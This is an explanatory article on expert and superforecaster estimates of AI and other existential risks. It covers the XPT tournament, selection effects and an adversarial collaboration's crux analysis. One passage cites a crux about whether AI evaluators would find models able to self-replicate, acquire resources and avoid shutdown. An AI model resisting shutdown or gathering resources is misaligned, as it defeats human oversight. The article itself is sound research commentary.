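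Researchers also have to record the first estimate before people hear the case for worrying, because a single evening can change newcomers' estimates a lot. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

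Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers for 89 of them.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
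|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it. The machine-learning authors who answered a similar question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2%, so most of the gap between this audience and that field existed before Soares spoke. Some of the gap must come from the wording, since the authors did not have to assume unimpeded development, and some from more than two years of AI progress.

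Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between people's familiarity with the arguments and their estimates before the talk. Selection at entry could produce that pattern, if the people who go to hear about a book with that title already find the danger plausible. The evidence is weak, though, because almost nobody in the survey could give a true baseline estimate. Of the 89 people, 73 were at least moderately familiar with the arguments, and only one had heard nothing about them.

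The rise during the evening is also hard to interpret. There was no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and Kestin and Soares accept that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher answers. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they were more easily swayed, or because they had more to learn. Nobody knows whether they still held their new views a month later.

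Hearing arguments about AI risk does not always make people more worried. In June 2023, an audience voted before and after a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points towards the sceptics, which won them the debate. A swing that small could have come from a change in who voted, but it is a reason not to treat the Harvard result as typical. The effect of an event probably depends on who speaks.

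Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot replace records from before and after people joined. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction should be a global priority than the 175 who had not. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. The same ambiguity affects *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts' familiarity with safety research and beliefs about the risk.

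### Going back to the same researchers

A cohort study also needs a measure of how much people's views change when they don't join such a community. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, came closest to measuring this for AI. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. As a group, the 49 had given a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2062. Three years later, that date had moved to 2076.

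With so few people, the overall change was not statistically significant. The result also varied with the question format. The p-value for the change was 0.03 among people who gave probabilities for set years, but 0.86 among people who gave years for set probabilities. These forecasts were also about when such machines will arrive, not about catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues also asked about outcomes as bad as extinction, but they pooled the answers of the 49 with those of newly recruited researchers, so their results don't show whether individuals became more or less worried.

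The dropout rate may be the most useful lesson for a cohort study, since only 14% of the original respondents ended up in the matched group. At that rate, only three or four of the 25 joiners in the example above would remain. People who answered twice might also differ from those who did not, which would introduce reporting selection into a study meant to isolate entry.

Trackers that follow named forecasters have less trouble with dropout, because these forecasters publish new dates for general AI without being asked. Following the same people also keeps a change in who is forecasting from looking like a change of mind. But people usually become well-known AI forecasters after years of thinking about AI, so a tracker starts too late to show what they believed at first. The LEAP panel, which surveys the same experts in every wave, has the same limitation.

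### Are economics students born or made?

Researchers have found since the 1960s that economics students tend to be more self-interested than other students. The economist Sonnabend notes that they still disagree about why. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $3 and the other nothing, so a player earned more by defecting whatever the other did. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%.

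To see whether teaching contributed, Frank and colleagues compared students in their first two years with students in their last two, using the games in which players could not promise to cooperate.

| Defection rate | First two years | Last two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% | −3.7 points |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% | −13.5 points |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points | +9.8 points |

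About two-thirds of the later gap was already present among the younger students. The rest arose because older students in other majors were more cooperative than younger ones, while older and younger economics students hardly differed. Someone who looked only at economics majors would have seen a slight rise in cooperation and missed the widening gap. However, the comparison has the same flaw as the German study of risk perception described earlier, because the younger and older students were different people.

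Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students in September and December, asking, for example, how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. Shifts towards less honest answers were most common in an economics class whose lecturer heavily emphasized the prisoner's dilemma. They were less common in a second economics class that spent less time on such material, and least common in an astronomy class. The two economics classes had given almost the same answers in September, so differences in who enrolled do not easily explain the later gap between them. But the questions were hypothetical, and the students might only have learned what people expect an economist to say.

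Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied real decisions by an entire student body. Each term, every student at the University of Zurich had to state on the registration form whether they would give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The university's records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five terms. Among new students, who decided before their first lecture, 68.0% of those in economics gave to at least one fund, compared with 72.8% of the others.

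Students at Zurich chose between business and general economics only after about two years, so Frey and Meier could compare how the two groups had behaved before the choice. Of the students who later chose general economics, 73% had given to a fund, compared with 61% of those who later chose business. Almost all of the selfishness that people attributed to economists came from future business students. A cohort study of risk estimates would likewise compare people's estimates from before they joined a risk-focused community.

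The Zurich records also show how departures can be mistaken for an effect of teaching. In a simple comparison, moving to the later stage of the degree was associated with a drop of 6.9 percentage points in economics students' probability of giving, relative to other students. But many students fail the exam between the stages, and those who pass may have been less generous all along. When Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions over time, they found no significant effect of studying economics. That comparison could use only the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once, and it does not rule out a small effect.

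More recent work has also found that teaching has little effect on how selfish students are. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi describes a study with three colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Economics courses did not significantly change students' preferences or policy views. Espín and co-authors surveyed more than 500 students and found that economics students were more self-interested than others from the first year. However, only the more senior economics students were more likely than their peers to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. Espín and co-authors concluded that selection explained the difference in preferences and teaching explained the difference in beliefs.

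The Zurich study's method is more useful for research on catastrophe than its result. A question on a form that every doctoral student has to complete would bring in far more answers than an emailed survey, and the university could repeat it each year, before and after some of the students joined a risk community. The finding that teaching had little effect is much harder to apply to risk estimates, because giving to a loan fund depends largely on preferences, whereas a probability of catastrophe is a belief. Espín and co-authors found signs that teaching affects beliefs. Economics lecturers also rarely discuss whether students should give to a loan fund, while members of a risk community often discuss the risk. Socialisation could therefore affect risk estimates more than it affected generosity in Zurich.

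## How do generalist forecasters with good track records compare with experts on catastrophe?

Generalist forecasters mostly give lower estimates than experts do. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 9% and 20%. Four months of paid discussion changed few minds. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from expertise, because many of the experts belonged to the risk-focused communities whose estimates a comparison group is meant to check.

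### Why superforecasters make a useful comparison

Nobody has recorded people's estimates before they join a risk community, so researchers have looked for a second group whose membership doesn't depend on views about catastrophe. Superforecasters come close to meeting this condition. They are volunteers who rank near the top of forecasting tournaments, in which organisers ask for probabilities on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the XPT's superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or performed very well in later tournaments held by the company Good Judgment Inc.

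A person can do well in forecasting tournaments without having any opinion about engineered viruses or advanced AI, so superforecasters are not selected directly for their views on these risks. They still aren't a random sample of competent people, because they chose to enter the tournaments, and the habits that helped them do well could also affect how they think about catastrophe.

### How the tournament worked

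The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so there must have been more than 80.) To find experts, the institute wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts reviewed their publications and work histories, and a third helped settle disagreements. The final group had 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run threats to humanity in general.

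Clancy (2023) describes the four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again. Finally, the teams saw one another's forecasts and arguments and could update a last time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

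The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Accuracy prizes make little sense for 2100, so for questions about later dates it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. It also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments. The institute advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

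### The estimates

The headline medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and most of the figures for particular risks come from Hadshar and Williams. In the table, "experts" on a particular risk means only specialists in that subject. Under the tournament's definition, a fall in the world population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
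|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
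| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

Specialists and superforecasters differed by similar ratios on extinction from nuclear war and from AI. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war 7.4 times as high as superforecasters did, and AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI 7.9 times as high. The institute describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which matches the differences in percentage points. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

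The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens depends on the answers of very few experts. The tournament's funders worried that debating such scenarios might produce dangerous information, so the institute asked about them only in private surveys before and after the tournament. The figures in the table come from the second survey, which 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed, so the expert median is one person's answer, the fourth highest of the seven.

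Participants did debate a milder question, about pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. For engineered pathogens, Clancy reports median forecasts by 2100 of 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among domain experts. For natural ones, the medians were 3.6% and 8.1%. The arguments about natural pathogens help to explain the gap. Teams most often put the historical rate of such epidemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several noted that this would imply a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. Both groups went well below that, mostly because of modern medicine, but superforecasters cut the historical figure by a factor of about six and experts by a factor of less than three. The groups could differ in how far they adjusted a shared starting point without either knowing a fact that the other lacked.

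The two groups were much closer on specific routes to a biological disaster. Williams reports that biorisk experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people by 2050, slightly fewer than the superforecasters' 0.68. Experts expected more bioweapon attacks killing over 1,000 (3.4 against 2), but their median for attacks killing over 100,000 was zero, below the superforecasters' figure. Yet the experts gave extinction a hundred times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is odd given that they expected fewer of the deadliest attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that experts had in mind a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

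Part of the disagreement about AI was over timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

| Median estimate after the tournament | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
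| Extinction by 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts narrows a little if both assume the same arrival date, and much more if the forecasts extend another century. Many superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to arrive later. The comparison is rough because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the conditional questions did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

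The disagreement matters for policy. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk that it helps people to build biological weapons. He estimated that the domain experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. Someone who places a high value on humanity's distant future could conclude from the experts' figure that speeding up science does more harm than good, but would have to place an extremely high value on that future to conclude the same from the superforecasters' figure. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but says so only in the final section and otherwise tries to stay neutral on assumptions that the data can't settle.

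### Disagreement inside each group

Superforecasters' estimates varied so widely that the median is a poor guide to what a typical superforecaster believed. In the tournament's published data on extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some people answered exactly zero. AI experts' estimates varied less. Of the 29 who answered, all but two gave figures between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

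Of all the groups, the 15 specialists in existential risk in general agreed with one another most. Their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 mostly fell within one or two orders of magnitude, with essentially no outliers. Entry into the field and socialisation within it would both produce such agreement in a group defined by its interest in catastrophe, but so would shared evidence. With only 15 people, the agreement could also be chance. They disagreed enormously about AI extinction by 2030, so they had not simply adopted a common set of numbers.

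The medians are more precise than the scatter suggests. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for total extinction risk was about twice the lower limit for superforecasters, three times for domain experts and five times for the general specialists. A sixfold difference between superforecasters and domain experts is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. But the intervals only reflect uncertainty from sampling a limited number of people, and they would be just as narrow if the whole pool were biased in the same direction.

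Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that subject knowledge was not the main source of disagreement. Few people are experts on all three, so a general view of how fragile civilisation is probably influenced their answers. People who see civilisation as more fragile may also be more likely to make a career of studying catastrophe, which would produce estimator selection.

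### Four months of discussion

The institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial rewards for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also concluded in the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially moved the other. They argue that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no outcome would soon show whether they were right. For example, people with strong concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

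In the private surveys on pathogens, each group's median estimate for extinction from a natural pathogen fell by an order of magnitude between the first survey and the second. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median also fell by an order of magnitude, but the experts' rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart. Williams reports that these changes also hold among people who completed both surveys, so dropout did not cause them.

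Several participants commented on the discussions, under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement and elsewhere. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning was hard to remember. This participant had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another had never seen a comment thread change minds on such a complex subject and wanted to organise calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

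A superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most colleagues thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. This participant would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, questions whose answers would be expected to change people's estimates, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. The participant also said that discussion yielded very little after the first couple of weeks.

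Others complained about the quality of the forecasts. One recalled teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Only a few participants chose to write about the experience, but they agree that much of the exchange was slow and shallow. The XPT is therefore good evidence that large panels working through text threads don't converge, but weaker evidence about what a longer and more focused discussion would achieve.

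### Selection among the experts

The XPT's superforecasters came from tournaments on other subjects, but many of its experts came from organisations set up to address catastrophic risk. The organisers advertised for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". According to the institute's full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

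The institute accepts that this probably affected the results. When a reader of Williams asked whether the biorisk experts were unusually worried, the institute replied that it would expect them to be more concerned than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. It had recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations working on existential risk. It also said it was unclear what a sampling frame for biorisk experts would look like. Such a frame is hard to define because doctors, virologists, weapons inspectors and public health officials could all arguably be called biorisk experts.

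Dropout may have skewed the expert group further. A commenter on the announcement gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The pathogen surveys are consistent with those rates, since the number of biorisk experts fell from 14 to seven and that of superforecasters from 89 to 73. (The count of 14 is from Williams; the full report gives 12.) AI experts seem to have stayed at a higher rate, with up to 23 of 32 answering the AI questions in the post-tournament survey.

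The commenter suspected that personality influenced who joined and who stayed. Spending months on a tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange use of time for a professor or an engineer, so the professors and engineers who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. To test this, the commenter proposed giving everyone a personality questionnaire and recruiting a third group, such as equally busy academics who work on unrelated topics. If those academics also gave high estimates, willingness to join would explain part of the gap. A simpler check would be to compare the first forecasts of experts who later left with those of experts who stayed.

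The nuclear figures make it harder to attribute everything to ties to effective altruism. People in that movement generally consider nuclear war much less likely than AI to end humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of its best-known writers on the subject, put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. The XPT's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, a narrower outcome. If they had absorbed the movement's views, their estimate should have been lower. They could still have been a selected group, because people may enter the nuclear field for the same kind of reason that others enter AI safety.

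The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used an AI model to compare the report with the journal version. The comparison suggested that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the revision left out several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal said this assessment could be wrong. More statistical inference would be especially useful for the smallest groups, such as the seven biorisk experts.

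### Later studies of nuclear war and AI-enabled pandemics

In 2024 the institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risk, repeated the comparison for nuclear war. This time 110 experts, compared with 12 in the XPT, and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

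A fivefold gap in a much larger sample suggests that the difference in the XPT was not peculiar to its dozen nuclear specialists. Beliefs about AI can't be the main cause of this gap, because the questions were not about AI. But people who study nuclear war may have chosen the field because they thought such a war likely, and superforecasters may give low figures for any disaster. It is also possible that the experts know more, and the comparison can't separate these three explanations.

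The superforecasters' answer is also hard to reconcile with the XPT. In 2022, the median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The later study's threshold was only 10 million deaths, which must be at least as likely, yet its median was lower. The later study covered about 21 years instead of 28, but reducing 1.83% proportionally would still leave about 1.4%. Different people answered in different years, so no individual need have been inconsistent. Still, a median superforecaster estimate of a rare event could easily be several times too high or too low.

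For a 2025 study of pandemics, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving practical problems in virus research. Both groups thought safeguards could cancel most of the increase.

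Experts and superforecasters also did not expect AI to reach certain capabilities that raise the risk until 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the test. Adding superforecasters to a panel can correct a bias that only the experts have, but not a mistake that both groups make.

### Does LEAP show that the choice of experts caused the gap?

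In LEAP, the institute's current panel, superforecasters and experts gave similar probabilities, 70% and 62%, for a major harm event caused by AI before the end of 2050. LEAP's experts come from a different mix of fields than the XPT's, so the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT may have come from its choice of experts.

The evidence for that inference is weak because the two questions were very different. A harm event in LEAP needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while the XPT gap concerned events that kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. The XPT's participants also agreed on less extreme questions. When the institute compared the people most and least concerned about AI, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. A group with many members from risk-focused communities can therefore agree with a more sceptical group about the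 near future and still disagree about extinction.

Another possible explanation is that four years of rapid AI progress separate the two surveys. Superforecasters who doubted in 2022 that AI would soon matter may have changed their minds, which would have narrowed the gap regardless of which experts took part. In the 2026 results, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The two groups now have much the same expectations for the next few years, but nobody asked the XPT's participants about such restrictions.

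Comparing two groups of experts provides better evidence. AI experts in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. For a catastrophe of the same size, LEAP's experts gave 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Their overall estimate would be well below 12% unless they were nearly certain of rapid progress. Four years of advances should, if anything, have raised estimates, so the lower figure suggests that a broader pool of experts is less worried. Some of the difference could still come from the format, because LEAP described two specific futures before asking for a number.

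The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that LEAP wave gives only the experts' medians for the 10% threshold. The superforecasters' medians on the same question would be the most direct test. If they were close to 2% and 10%, that would fit the idea that the choice of experts produced much of the XPT's gap, though superforecasters might also have become more worried since 2022. If they were several times lower, the gap would have persisted despite a change in how the experts were recruited. To separate the effect of time, the institute could ask its original superforecasters the old XPT questions again.

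### Whether skill on short questions carries over

Superforecasters earned their label on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, distant dates or unprecedented events. Forecasts of very small probabilities are especially hard to check. Researchers can test whether events a forecaster calls 75% likely happen about three-quarters of the time, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts this way would take millions of them. Karger, the institute's research director, accepts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the XPT's estimates could be too high or too low.

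The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Short-term questions may also reward forecasters for expecting little change, a habit that does not suit long-term questions. Dramatic events usually fail to happen within a few months, so these forecasters tend to score well. Over 80 years, however, small risks add up, and an annual risk of 0.1% gives about an 8% chance of at least one event. Someone used to treating 0.1% as practically zero could therefore underestimate the long-run danger. Experts who spend their careers imagining disasters may instead overestimate it, because they can picture disasters so easily.

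Superforecasters can also influence one another's views, since Hadshar describes them as a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The superforecaster who wanted to focus on cruxes recalled that many colleagues saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That was a reasonable lesson from the history of the field, but forecasters who share it will tend to be wrong together if AI progress doesn't follow the earlier pattern.

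Other forecasters with strong records have given much higher estimates. Comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compare the XPT with Samotsvety, a forecasting team. Samotsvety's 13 members put the risk of an AI takeover far above the 2.13% that the XPT's 88 superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe. The two questions differ, and the XPT's larger sample is a reason to prefer it. But a reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus had both performed strongly in a public contest, and both gave higher AI estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that community ties could explain this. Selecting people for accuracy still doesn't reliably produce low estimates, and the result may depend on which accurate forecasters a study recruits.

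Some participants doubted that the XPT had chosen its superforecasters carefully. One who had no forecasting credentials believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, and another suspected that the selection had been lax. These doubts conflict with Williams's account of the selection criteria. The first participant may have misunderstood which group they were in.

It is also unclear which kind of knowledge matters most for a question like extinction from AI. Building software does not teach people how governments and armies would respond to a hostile AI, which superforecasters may understand better. But superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened. There are many past elections and wars to draw on, but nobody has yet observed a machine more capable than its makers trying to take control, so their track record provides little guidance on that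 part of the question.

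## What happened when concerned experts and sceptics worked on AI risk together?

Concerned experts and sceptics still disagreed by a factor of more than 150 after working together for eight weeks. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a follow-up to the XPT, in which neither side had persuaded the other. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could describe each other's arguments fairly well. They also looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer by 2030. By their own forecasts, even the best of these would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

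### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, two people with competing views work in good faith towards a joint belief, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, which credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In science this usually means designing a study together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes opposing scientists who jointly design decisive tests. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on its own study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give two common rules. Each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and both must agree in advance what evidence would change their views. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

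Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. The participants therefore looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030, and each estimated how the answers would change their view of the risk.

### Eight weeks of discussion

This study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

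The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts who took the risk seriously. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and tried to come up with cruxes. Moderators from the institute ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

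Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the arguments made in the study explain little of this. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than they expected. The group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The same participant gave the median answer at the start and the end, and lowered it because of events outside the study.

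Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. A few moved partly because of what other people believed. One doubled a forecast after seeing that most of the others were higher, a small socialisation effect within the panel. The two groups' final estimates nearly overlapped, with the lowest in the concerned group at 2.4% and the highest among the sceptics at 2%.

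### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other, or might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about the near future but not about later decades, or they might have had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

To test the first explanation, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The answers mostly matched. For example, concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants saw aligning AI with human values as an unsolved technical problem. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

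A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because no neutral judge tested whether the summaries could pass for ones written by the other side.

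### Scoring a crux

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four more detailed ones that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the AI risk if it was. From these estimates, the institute calculated the implied risk if the answer was no.

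A simple way to score a crux is to calculate how far a person expects the answer to shift their risk estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a yes. Their estimate would rise to 30% after a yes and fall to 5% after a no, which is consistent with the starting estimate because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The shifts are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

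Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms instead of points, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They define a crux's *value of information* as the expected improvement in a person's log score from learning the answer. (A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened.) Let *p* be the current estimate of the risk, *c* the chance of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and a no. Then

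value of information = *c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*)

where *D*(*x*, *y*) = *x* log(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)), with logarithms to base 10. *D* measures how much someone would lose by forecasting *y* if the right probability was *x*. In the example above, the value of information is about 0.019. A perfect crux, which revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.141, so this one achieves about 14% of the maximum.

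The most valuable question resolving by 2030 reached only 2.4% of the maximum value for the median member of the concerned group and 1.2% for the median sceptic. The question each person found most valuable reached a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

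The *value of discrimination* measures how much a crux would narrow the disagreement between two people. It equals their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). A negative score means the answer would probably drive them further apart. Since the two people may also disagree about how likely the answer is to be yes, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

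### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The strongest crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question would narrow the disagreement more than any other.

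The 5% figure comes from the pair with the median score. The sceptic, alias Blake, put the AI risk at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. After a yes, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. After a no, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. When each answer is weighted by its probability, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 points, though a weighted average of the two gaps gives a fall of about 1.0.

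The fall is small because consistent forecasters cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of Yael's forecasts after a yes (30.5%) and after a no (19.4%), weighted by Yael's own chance of a yes. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which gives more weight to a no, the answer that would lower Yael's forecast. To close most of a gap, two people would have to disagree sharply about the answer but agree about what it would mean.

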